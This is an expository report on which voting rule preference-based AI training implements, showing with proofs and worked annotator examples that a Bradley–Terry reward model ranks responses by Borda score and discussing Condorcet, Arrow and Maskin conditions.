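# Which Voting Rule Preference-Based AI Training Implements

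## Training on human comparisons as a form of voting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' output. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, after which it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further so that it answers questions, and does so in a way people like. Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. RLHF turns many such comparisons into a training signal.

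The people who compare responses, called annotators, often disagree. For example, one may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one. Training combines their judgments into one model, so it has to settle these disagreements somehow. Since the 1950s, social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has dealt with the similar problem of turning many people's different rankings of the same options into one collective decision. Since about 2023, a number of researchers have used it to work out which voting rule the training amounts to, treating annotators as voters and possible responses as candidates.

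### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a model, called the base policy, that developers have already taught to answer questions by showing it examples. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here each action is a whole response. For a prompt $x$, the developers typically sample two responses from a model and ask an annotator which is better. They add each comparison to the dataset as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

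The developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each response to a prompt a single number. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with comparisons they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a fixed prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

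$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only gaps matter. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so a score means nothing except in relation to other scores for the same prompt.

Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, or equivalently minimising the loss

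$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

A comparison adds about 0.05 to this sum if the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends the Bradley–Terry model because it yields a simple loss, but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

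Last comes the policy step. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and goes wrong on text unlike anything in its training data, developers also penalise departures from the base policy. The objective is

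$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained policy $\pi$ and the base policy give every response the same probability, and grows as $\pi$ shifts probability towards responses that the base policy seldom produced. The weight $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation of the reward. (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), writes the weight as $1/\beta$, which reverses the meaning of a large $\beta$.) This objective has an exact solution, which matters later for how the reward ranking turns into probabilities. A popular shortcut,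 Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses that solution to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

In early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, training a model after its first stage mostly meant RLHF, but by 2026 RLHF is one component among several. Lambert divides the later training into instruction tuning on worked examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Most of the newest work is on verifiable rewards, but developers still use preference training. Lambert lists Claude, Llama 3, Nvidia's Nemotron and Tülu 3 among the models that use RLHF. The Allen Institute for AI, which documented the whole process of training Tülu 3, used about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1 is best known for learning from checkable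 problems, but its last training stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. Lambert also says that most preference tuning uses Bradley–Terry models, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a paper on reward model design, describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the typical choice. It is harder to say how closely the newest commercial models follow this, because their developers do not publish full recipes.

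When a program can check the answer, training does not use annotators' opinions. Preference training handles the rest, which Lambert describes as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This matters for the voting question because two reasonable people can want different things in these areas.

### Noise or disagreement

Suppose five annotators compare two responses, red and blue, to the same prompt, and three pick blue. If $d$ is blue's reward minus red's, this pair contributes $-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d)$ to the loss. That contribution is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 3/5$, or $d = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

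Very different groups of people could have produced those five labels. Blue may be slightly better by a standard that everyone shares, and each annotator, judging in a hurry, has a 60% chance of noticing. Or three people may firmly prefer blue and two firmly prefer red, and all five would give the same answer tomorrow. The loss is identical in both cases because it contains no term for who gave a label or why. In the hurried group, 0.41 estimates a real quantity, and more labels would make the estimate more precise. The divided group has no shared quantity to estimate. Asking more people of the same two kinds would measure the size of the split more precisely, but the fitted number would still be a way of weighing three people against two.

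The usual statistical account of reward modelling assumes that annotators disagree only by mistake. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that RLHF methods posit a true reward function, which people's choices reflect up to noise. They argue that when the labels come from diverse people, fitting this function becomes an "intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Halpern and colleagues make the same point about annotators who inherently disagree, and add that the training objective alone cannot show whether its way of combining their preferences is a good one.

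Neither noise nor real disagreement explains all the data. Annotators do make mistakes, which are sensibly treated as noise, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But the training loss is the same in both cases, so a developer who mistakes disagreement for noise gets no warning, only a reward model that gives two responses modestly different scores.

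This matters for the ranking once there is a third response, but hardly matters with two, because the sign of $d$ then follows the majority on either account.

### Five annotators and three responses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Here the colours stand for three possible responses to one prompt, and the people stand for annotators. Each cell under a colour gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's, and the last two columns give scores explained below.

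| Response | over red | over green | over blue | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Green | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 2 |

No Bradley–Terry model reproduces this table. To match blue's 0.6 share against both red and green, blue's reward must exceed each of theirs by 0.41. Red and green would then have equal rewards, and the model would predict an even split between them, but all five annotators prefer red. Any fitted model must therefore get at least one share wrong. The loss contains a voting rule in the sense that it determines how these errors are spread across the three pairs, and therefore which response gets the highest reward.

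Two voting rules matter most below. The first uses the *Borda score* of a response, which is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another response drawn from the comparison set. Red's score is 0.7, the average of 1.0 and 0.4. The older way of counting, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives the same order. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

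A response's *Copeland score* is the number of other responses it beats by majority, regardless of the margin. Blue beats both others by three to two, so it scores 2. Red beats only green, so it scores 1.

Borda therefore ranks red first and Copeland ranks blue first, from the same five ballots. They differ because Borda counts the margin of each win, so red's unanimous win over green more than makes up for its narrow loss to blue, while Copeland treats a five-to-nothing win the same as a three-to-two win. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as Borda, as a short proof shows.

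A response that beats every other response by majority is a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet. Blue is one here, but a Condorcet winner does not always exist. In another small example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This pattern is a *majority cycle*, and it arises even though each person's ranking is consistent. Every response then has a Borda score of 0.5 and a Copeland score of 1, so both rules need a tie-break to pick a winner.

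Social choice theorists compare voting rules by checking which axioms, or properties that a good rule ought to have, each one satisfies. One of the weakest axioms is *Pareto efficiency*, also called unanimity: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the rule must rank the preferred response higher. All five annotators prefer red to green, so a Pareto-efficient rule must rank red above green, as Borda and Copeland both do here.

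*Pairwise-majority consistency* is more demanding. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must output that ranking. In the example, majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green, so the ranking is blue, red, green. Copeland returns this ranking and Borda does not, so Borda violates the axiom. If the majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the axiom does not apply. For reward models that can express only certain rankings of the responses, the axiom applies only if the majority's ranking is one of them.

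### How far the comparison with elections holds

An election has a short list of candidates, and each voter can rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024) compared elections with RLHF in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* and found that the two differ in nearly every respect.

In a textbook election, the candidates are fixed and finite, and each voter submits a full ballot. In RLHF, the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, and annotators see only samples of them. Each annotator compares a few pairs, only a few annotators see any given response, and there is no guarantee about which annotators see which responses. The annotators may also be unrepresentative of the people who will use the model. An election has to produce a winner, whereas a reward model must score any response, including ones that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig liken this to an election that must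 rate both the current candidates and anyone who might run in future.

The table of pairwise shares above is an idealisation that developers never have. Most pairs of responses have no label, and the reward model fills in the rest from whatever regularities it has learned. Halpern and colleagues identify three separate generalisations: from compared responses to new ones, from the training prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. They also note that users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and the policy may not share the reward model's good properties.

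Some voting axioms apply to preference-based training better than others. Dai and Fleisig see no clear equivalent of the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, because choosing one winner is no longer the main aim. They also think strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a better result, is less pressing when there are so many responses. Conitzer and colleagues worry about it more. Their example is an annotator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, expects two others to give it 6 each, and therefore enters 0, lowering the average from 5 to 4.

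Dai and Fleisig redefine unanimity and Condorcet consistency to cover unseen responses and unseen annotators. They model each annotator as having a numerical reward for every response, and their Condorcet condition requires the rule to follow the population's *average* difference in reward, which they treat as capturing majority preference. This can give a different result from the original condition. If three annotators prefer blue by one unit each and two prefer red by five units each, the majority favours blue but the average favours red. An axiom's requirements can therefore change when it is carried over from elections, so the meaning of a claim that a training method "satisfies Condorcet" depends on the definition used.

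The theorems of social choice still apply exactly in the narrower setting of one prompt, a finite set of responses and known preference shares for every pair. Results about that setting isolate the aggregation step from other possible sources of error. However, *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, warns that the Borda interpretation, though useful for intuition, may not hold exactly in deployed systems.

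### The case for choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory despite the imperfect fit. They reason that training on conflicting feedback will combine it somehow, and that people who ignore the existing theory will make naive mistakes or reinvent known solutions.

They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable rules each elect a different option. Four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, drops C and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by discarding its narrowest majority, elects B. A better rule can't be expected to settle which option should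 win. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator, so whoever chooses a rule has to decide which condition to give up.

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits from making that decision openly: a fairer system that includes a wider group of people, more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and broader acceptance of the result. The second benefit rests on research into how groups judge factual questions, and it belongs to the noise account, where many fallible people are trying to find the same answer. The other two concern people who want different things. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment that tests any of these benefits.

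The paper describes some concrete designs. In the simplest, several annotators rank the same set of responses, an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the developers then fit the reward model to the combined ranking. This requires more annotation work, though the paper does not estimate how much, because several people must judge responses that a single annotator would otherwise have ranked alone. Written principles could also serve as voters. In Constitutional AI, a language model labels the comparisons by consulting a list of such principles, and developers could treat each principle as a voter with its own ranking.

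## Why a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score

Under idealised conditions, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and shows which conditions matter and why.

### The theorem and its conditions

Take one prompt and a finite set of responses, and write $P(a \succ b)$ for the share of the population that prefers $a$ to $b$. Assume that the developers know this share for every pair. To form a pair, they draw both responses independently from the same distribution $D$. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

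$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a,b} D(a)\,D(b)\,P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

and the Borda score takes the form

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \sum_{b} D(b)\,P(a \succ b).$$

Two independent draws can produce the same response, which counts as a tie, so $P(a \succ a) = 1/2$. If all three colours in the earlier example are equally likely, this convention changes their scores from 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.30 but does not change their order.

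In the form that Halpern and colleagues give it, the theorem concerns a reward function $r^*$ that has finite values and minimises this loss over all possible reward functions. For any two responses that $D$ can produce,

$$r^*(a) > r^*(b) \iff \mathrm{Borda}(a) > \mathrm{Borda}(b).$$

Knowing the population shares removes sampling error. The theorem also holds exactly for a small group if each member compares every pair once and the group's own shares replace the population's. Drawing both responses from one distribution means that every response is compared against the same mix of responses. A later section covers what happens when some are compared against weaker responses than others. The theorem also requires that fitting can change the reward for one response without changing the rest. A neural network with shared parameters doesn't always allow this, and a separate section covers restricted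 reward classes.

The requirement of a finite minimum is not always met. If all five annotators had put green last, green would win no comparisons, and every further cut to its reward would lower the loss, so no finite reward would minimize it. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford found the condition that rules this out. However the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group must beat some response in the other at least once. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) credits him with showing that the best fit then exists and is unique, up to adding the same constant to every reward. The five annotators' actual rankings meet the condition because green beats blue twice, blue beats red three times, and red beats green all five times.

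Penalising large rewards also guarantees a finite minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the developer sets. The penalised loss always has exactly one minimum. They prove that when pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the rewards at that minimum also follow the Borda order.

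### The proof

Start with a single pair. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $t = r(a) - r(b)$. The pair contributes $-p\log\sigma(t) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-t)$ to the loss. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, the derivative of the contribution is

$$-p\,\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big) + (1-p)\,\sigma(t) = \sigma(t) - p.$$

This is the share that the model predicts minus the share that the annotators gave. Now change the reward of one response $a$, keep the other rewards fixed, and add up over its opponents:

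$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(a)} = D(a) \sum_b D(b)\Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - P(a \succ b)\Big].$$

At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response. Dividing by $D(a)$ gives

$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(r^*(a) - r^*(b)\big) = \mathrm{Borda}(a).$$

For each response, the average share of wins that the fitted model predicts equals the actual average share. The model can be wrong about every pair, as long as the errors for each response cancel out.

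The remaining step is to get from this equation to a ranking. Define

$$f(t) = \sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(t - r^*(b)\big),$$

the average share of wins that the model would predict for a response with reward $t$. The logistic function always rises, so $f$ always rises as well. The balance equation is just $f(r^*(a)) = \mathrm{Borda}(a)$, with the same function $f$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

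This last step depends on the common distribution $D$. If each response faced its own mix of opponents, each would have its own $f$, and the order of the scores would no longer determine the order of the rewards. Under uniform sampling, the penalty on large rewards does not break this step, because it adds the same positive multiple of $t$ to $f$ for every response, and the sum still increases with $t$.

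### The five annotators again

In the example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, red has 7 wins across the annotators' comparisons, blue has 6 and green has 2. Dividing by five gives the totals that the fitted model must reproduce:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma(r_{\text{red}} - r_{\text{green}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{red}} - r_{\text{blue}}) &= 1.4,\\
\sigma(r_{\text{blue}} - r_{\text{green}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{blue}} - r_{\text{red}}) &= 1.2,\\
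\sigma(r_{\text{green}} - r_{\text{red}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{green}} - r_{\text{blue}}) &= 0.4.
\end{aligned}$$

Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set green's reward to 0. The fitted rewards are then about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. Red ranks first, although three of the five annotators put blue first.

| Pair | Annotators' share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
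| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The fitted model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. Its errors on the three pairs are all the same size, about 17.6 percentage points, because with three responses the balance equations force them to be equal. The model understates red's win over green, so it must overstate red's result against blue by the same amount to keep red's total correct. That also understates blue's result against red, so the model must overstate blue's result against green by the same amount.

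The Borda count doesn't require full ballots, because the pair shares contain everything it uses. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives the conversion from net margins to the older point system. A response's points equal half its net margin over all its opponents, plus half the number of voters times the number of opponents. Red beats green by five votes and loses to blue by one, so its net margin is 4 and its point total is $4/2 + 5 \times 2/2 = 7$, the same as before.

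### An order rather than a score

The theorem fixes the order of the rewards, which rise with the Borda scores but not linearly. They change fastest near the lowest and highest scores. With only two responses, raising the share of comparisons one response wins from 50% to 60% widens the reward gap by 0.41, while raising it from 89% to 99% widens the gap by about 2.5. The relation is much closer to linear near the middle, and a heavy penalty on large rewards makes it even more linear.

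The theorem implies that DPO multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is larger for responses with higher Borda scores. The Stanford chapter *Aggregation* makes the stronger claim that this factor is proportional to the Borda score, which does not follow from the theorem. The size of the factor depends on the rewards and on $\beta$, which this report covers later.

The fitted rewards also don't determine the majorities. In a second group of five, two people rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, red, green; and one ranks green, red, blue. The points are again 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so the three equations above give the same rewards. But in this group red beats blue by three to two and green by four to one, so red is the Condorcet winner, whereas in the first group it was blue.

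If every annotator compares every pair, training cannot distinguish the two groups. Rewriting the loss with the identity $\log\sigma(t) - \log\sigma(-t) = t$ shows that it depends on the annotators' choices only through each response's total number of wins. Every reward function therefore has the same loss on both groups' data, and a developer would see identical loss curves. Comparing the model's predictions with the annotators' choices on each pair would reveal the difference, since the predictions are off by 17.6 points on each pair for the first group and by only 2.4 for the second. That comparison requires several labels for the same pair, though, and preference datasets often have just one.

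### Why the logistic function is special

A link function turns a reward gap into a probability, and the logistic function is one of several. The best-known alternative is the probit, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. The Borda result does not carry over exactly to the probit, even though the two S-shaped curves look much alike.

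For a general link $F$, the derivative of one pair's contribution to the loss is

$$w(t)\,\big[F(t) - p\big], \qquad w(t) = \frac{F'(t)}{F(t)\,\big(1 - F(t)\big)}.$$

The prediction error is now multiplied by a weight $w(t)$. The logistic function satisfies $F' = F(1-F)$, so its weight is 1 for every pair and drops out. The probit's weight is about 1.60 when two responses have equal rewards, 1.81 when the gap is 1 and 2.43 when the gap is 2, so errors count for more on pairs with larger reward gaps. At the minimum, the probit's weighted errors average to zero, and the plain average share of wins no longer determines the ranking.

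After a small change to the colour example, a probit fit reverses the Borda order of the top two colours. Let 33 of 100 annotators rank red, green, blue, and let the other 67 rank blue, red, green. Blue has 134 Borda points and red has 133. The logistic fit also ranks blue first, with rewards of about 1.63 for blue, 1.61 for red and 0 for green. The probit fit ranks red first, with rewards of about 0.99 for red and 0.96 for blue.

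The example had to be a near-tie. With these two types of annotator, the logistic fit ranks red first once the red-first type makes up more than a third of the group. The probit fit switches to red at about 32%, and majority rule switches at 50%. In this family of examples at least, choosing the probit over the logistic matters far less than choosing Borda over majority rule, but three-response examples can't establish how large the difference gets with many responses.

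The logistic function is the only link with a constant weight, up to rescaling the reward. A constant weight means $F' = cF(1-F)$ for some number $c$, and the only solution with $F(0) = 1/2$ is $\sigma(ct)$. So the exact theorem comes from the particular match between the loss and the logistic curve, not merely from fitting one number per response.

A mismatch between the logistic curve and people's actual behaviour does not always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a population in which each response has an average utility plus random variation that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, as in Thurstone's model, where the variation is normal. They prove that, under a mild condition on the variation, the ordinary logistic fit still ranks responses by average utility. The Borda scores follow the same order. The Borda and average-utility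 orders can differ when the variation has more structure, for example when the people who like one response systematically dislike another.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The central equation predates the name Bradley–Terry. Zermelo (1929) used it in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* to rate chess players from tournament results. His model gives each player $i$ a positive strength $u_i$, and the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is $u_i/(u_i + u_j)$. Replacing each strength $u$ with $e^r$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* notes that a draw adds half a point to each player's score, and the Borda score above treats ties the same way.

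Zermelo also had to deal with missing minima. According to Glickman's (2013) *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, the first half of Zermelo's paper splits tournaments into separate collections of players so that the optimisation makes sense, and the second half solves it numerically. In a full round robin, where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players by points, just as an ordinary league table does. Zermelo's method is more useful for uneven schedules, where the two rankings can disagree.

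Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Ford in 1957 independently derived the balance equation, and Halpern and colleagues trace later restatements to Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. By their account, all of these writers assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption the ranking is hardly controversial, because each player has a true strength and the stronger player wins more. The theorem above holds without this assumption, even when the shares come from a divided electorate or a majority cycle. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), which connected Zermelo's ratings to Borda's voting rule, is the closest earlier statement that Halpern and colleagues find.

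Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, studied when various ranking methods approach an optimal ranking as the data grow. They found that a version of the Borda count does so under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly more general than the Bradley–Terry model. "More surprisingly", they wrote, fitting a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood also succeeds under that condition, even where the model is false. The theorem makes this much less surprising, because the two methods return the same ranking when every pair carries equal weight, so if one succeeds, the other should too.

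What Siththaranjan and colleagues added in 2023 was an account of why the shares in human feedback would fail to fit the model in the first place. They call the cause *hidden context*, meaning any information that affects an annotator's label but that the reward model does not receive as input. Formally, the utility of a response is $u(a, z)$, where $z$ stands for the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next. The share that prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

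$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

The reward model has to give $a$ a single number, although $u(a, z)$ varies with the context $z$. The theorem applies to any set of shares, including these, so the fitted rewards combine the contexts by Borda score.

Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, which covers the disagreements discussed so far, but it can also include the instructions. Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has one part in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input doesn't show which question the annotator was answering. Passing circumstances, such as the day of the week, also count if they affect what people prefer. So do lapses of judgment, which one can represent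 by letting $z$ be a random error in the annotator's estimate of each response.

The previous section explained disagreement in two ways, as noise and as lasting differences between people. Both appear here as variation in $z$, and fitting the model treats them the same way, by averaging the comparison outcomes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, while the other 20% need the grant to afford college. If the chatbot has only two possible responses, one with the grant information and one without, the one without it wins 80% of comparisons, and its reward is higher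 by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The gap would be the same if the grant were only slightly useful to the 20%, because each comparison records which response a student preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

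## What Borda-style aggregation does when annotators disagree

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of the Borda count, which voting theorists have argued about since the eighteenth century.

### Unanimity holds, but majorities can lose

Borda-style aggregation is Pareto efficient. Suppose every annotator prefers red to green. If their rankings are consistent, each annotator also prefers red to everything they rank below green. Red therefore wins every comparison that green wins, as well as the comparison between the two, so it has the higher Borda score and the higher reward.

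This argument assumes that each pair's share comes from the whole group. In practice, different annotators label different pairs, and a small dataset can hide a unanimous preference. Suppose that, of the same five annotators, two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, but the data contain only four labels. One annotator picks red over green, a member of the smaller camp picks green over blue, and two members of the larger camp pick blue over red. Each label matches its annotator's ranking, but the fitted model scores green about 0.4 above red, even though all five annotators prefer red to green. If developers assign pairs to annotators at random, collecting more labels removes the problem.

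Borda gives majorities weaker protection. The earlier example with five annotators shows that it fails pairwise-majority consistency. It also fails Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. Blue is the Condorcet winner in that example, but Borda ranks red above it.

With more responses, Borda can overrule much larger majorities. Let a share $q$ of annotators rank blue first and red second, and let everyone else rank red first and blue last. With $m$ responses, blue averages $q(m-1)$ points per annotator and red averages $m-1-q$, so red comes first whenever

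$$q < \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

With three responses, blue needs more than two-thirds of the annotators to win. With ten, it needs more than 90%, so red would still win if 89% of annotators thought blue was the best response.

A Condorcet winner wins more than half the votes against every other response, so its Borda score is always above one half, the average score in the comparison set. Likewise, a response that loses every majority contest scores below one half and can't come first.

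### Compromise or blandness

In the ten-response case, 89% of annotators rank blue first and 11% rank it last, while everyone ranks red first or second. One can reasonably argue for either response. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses. It tends to pick a response that no group strongly objects to and to mark down polarising ones. They also present a criticism, which they trace to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's 2010 book *Majority Judgment*, that this tendency gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

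Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that helps explain the disagreement. When all responses are equally likely to appear in a comparison, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. An annotator who adores a response can do no more than rank it first, so intense feelings count for less than they would in an average of utilities. The researchers think this gives low-income students too little influence in the Pell Grant example, but they also caution that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

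Another example from the paper seems to count against the compromise defence. Response $a$ has utility 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Response $b$ has utility 3 for 90% of them and 1 for the others, and response $c$ has utility 2 for everyone. A 60% majority prefers $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, and $a$ has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. But $b$ beats $c$ by 90 to 10, which lifts its Borda score to 0.60, above 0.57 for $a$. Borda therefore ranks $b$ first, although the majority prefers $a$ and $a$ has higher average utility.

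However, the example depends on $a$ being worth 10 to its supporters. If it were worth only 3.5 to them, every annotator's labels would stay the same, but the averages would be 2.1 for $a$ and 2.8 for $b$, so Borda would pick the response with the higher average. Whether the compromise is good depends on how strongly people feel, which the labels do not record.

### Arrow's independence condition

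Response $b$ ranks first because it beats $c$ by a large margin. Without $c$, $a$ would beat $b$ by 60 to 40. Borda therefore violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem that requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Borda meets the theorem's three other, milder conditions. It produces a consistent ranking for any set of ballots, is Pareto efficient, and doesn't let a single voter always get their way.

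*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example of the failure. Out of 100 voters, 45 rank $x$, $z$, $y$ and 55 rank $y$, $x$, $z$. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, $x$ gets 245 points, $y$ 210 and $z$ 145. If the 45 voters instead rank $x$, $y$, $z$, then $x$ stays at 245 but $y$ rises to 255 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about $x$ and $y$.

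In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating annotators as the voters and stretches of dialogue as the options. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for aligning AI systems democratically, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use, for example in the model card, a document describing a model's properties. Mishra also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting more than one person decide their own private matters. Mishra therefore argues for aligning models with particular groups of users rather than building one for everybody.

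The case for disclosure is reasonable, but Arrow's theorem supports less than the paper's conclusion suggests. It shows that every rule breaks at least one of the four conditions, but some rules could still be much better than others. Mishra also discusses voting rules in general and does not analyse the Bradley–Terry loss. The Borda theorem shows that, for an unrestricted fit, training gives up independence. The remaining disagreement is about how much independence matters.

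### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin thinks independence is too strong a condition. People usually want it in order to prevent spoilers, which he illustrates with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40%, even though 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio draws votes away from Kasich. A rule that satisfies independence prevents this, but it also can't use evidence about how strongly people feel.

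This evidence is the number of options a voter places between two others. Someone who ranks $x$, $z$, $y$ probably sees a bigger difference between $x$ and $y$ than someone who ranks $x$, $y$, $z$. Maskin proves that this holds on average for an observer who, before seeing the ranking, has no reason to expect any option to be better than another. He therefore proposes a modified condition. If two sets of ballots agree on how each voter ranks $x$ and $y$, and on how many options each voter places between them, the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ must be the same. The example with 100 voters no longer counts as a violation, because $z$ moved out from between $x$ and $y$. Plurality and runoff voting still violate the modified condition.

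Maskin then shows that Borda is the only rule that meets both the modified condition and several others that most voting rules satisfy. The rule must always produce a ranking, treat all voters alike and all options alike, respond in the right direction when an option rises on someone's ballot, and avoid sudden jumps as the shares of voters change. If separate groups of voters each produce the same strict ranking, the top option must stay on top when the groups are combined. These conditions together imply Pareto efficiency.

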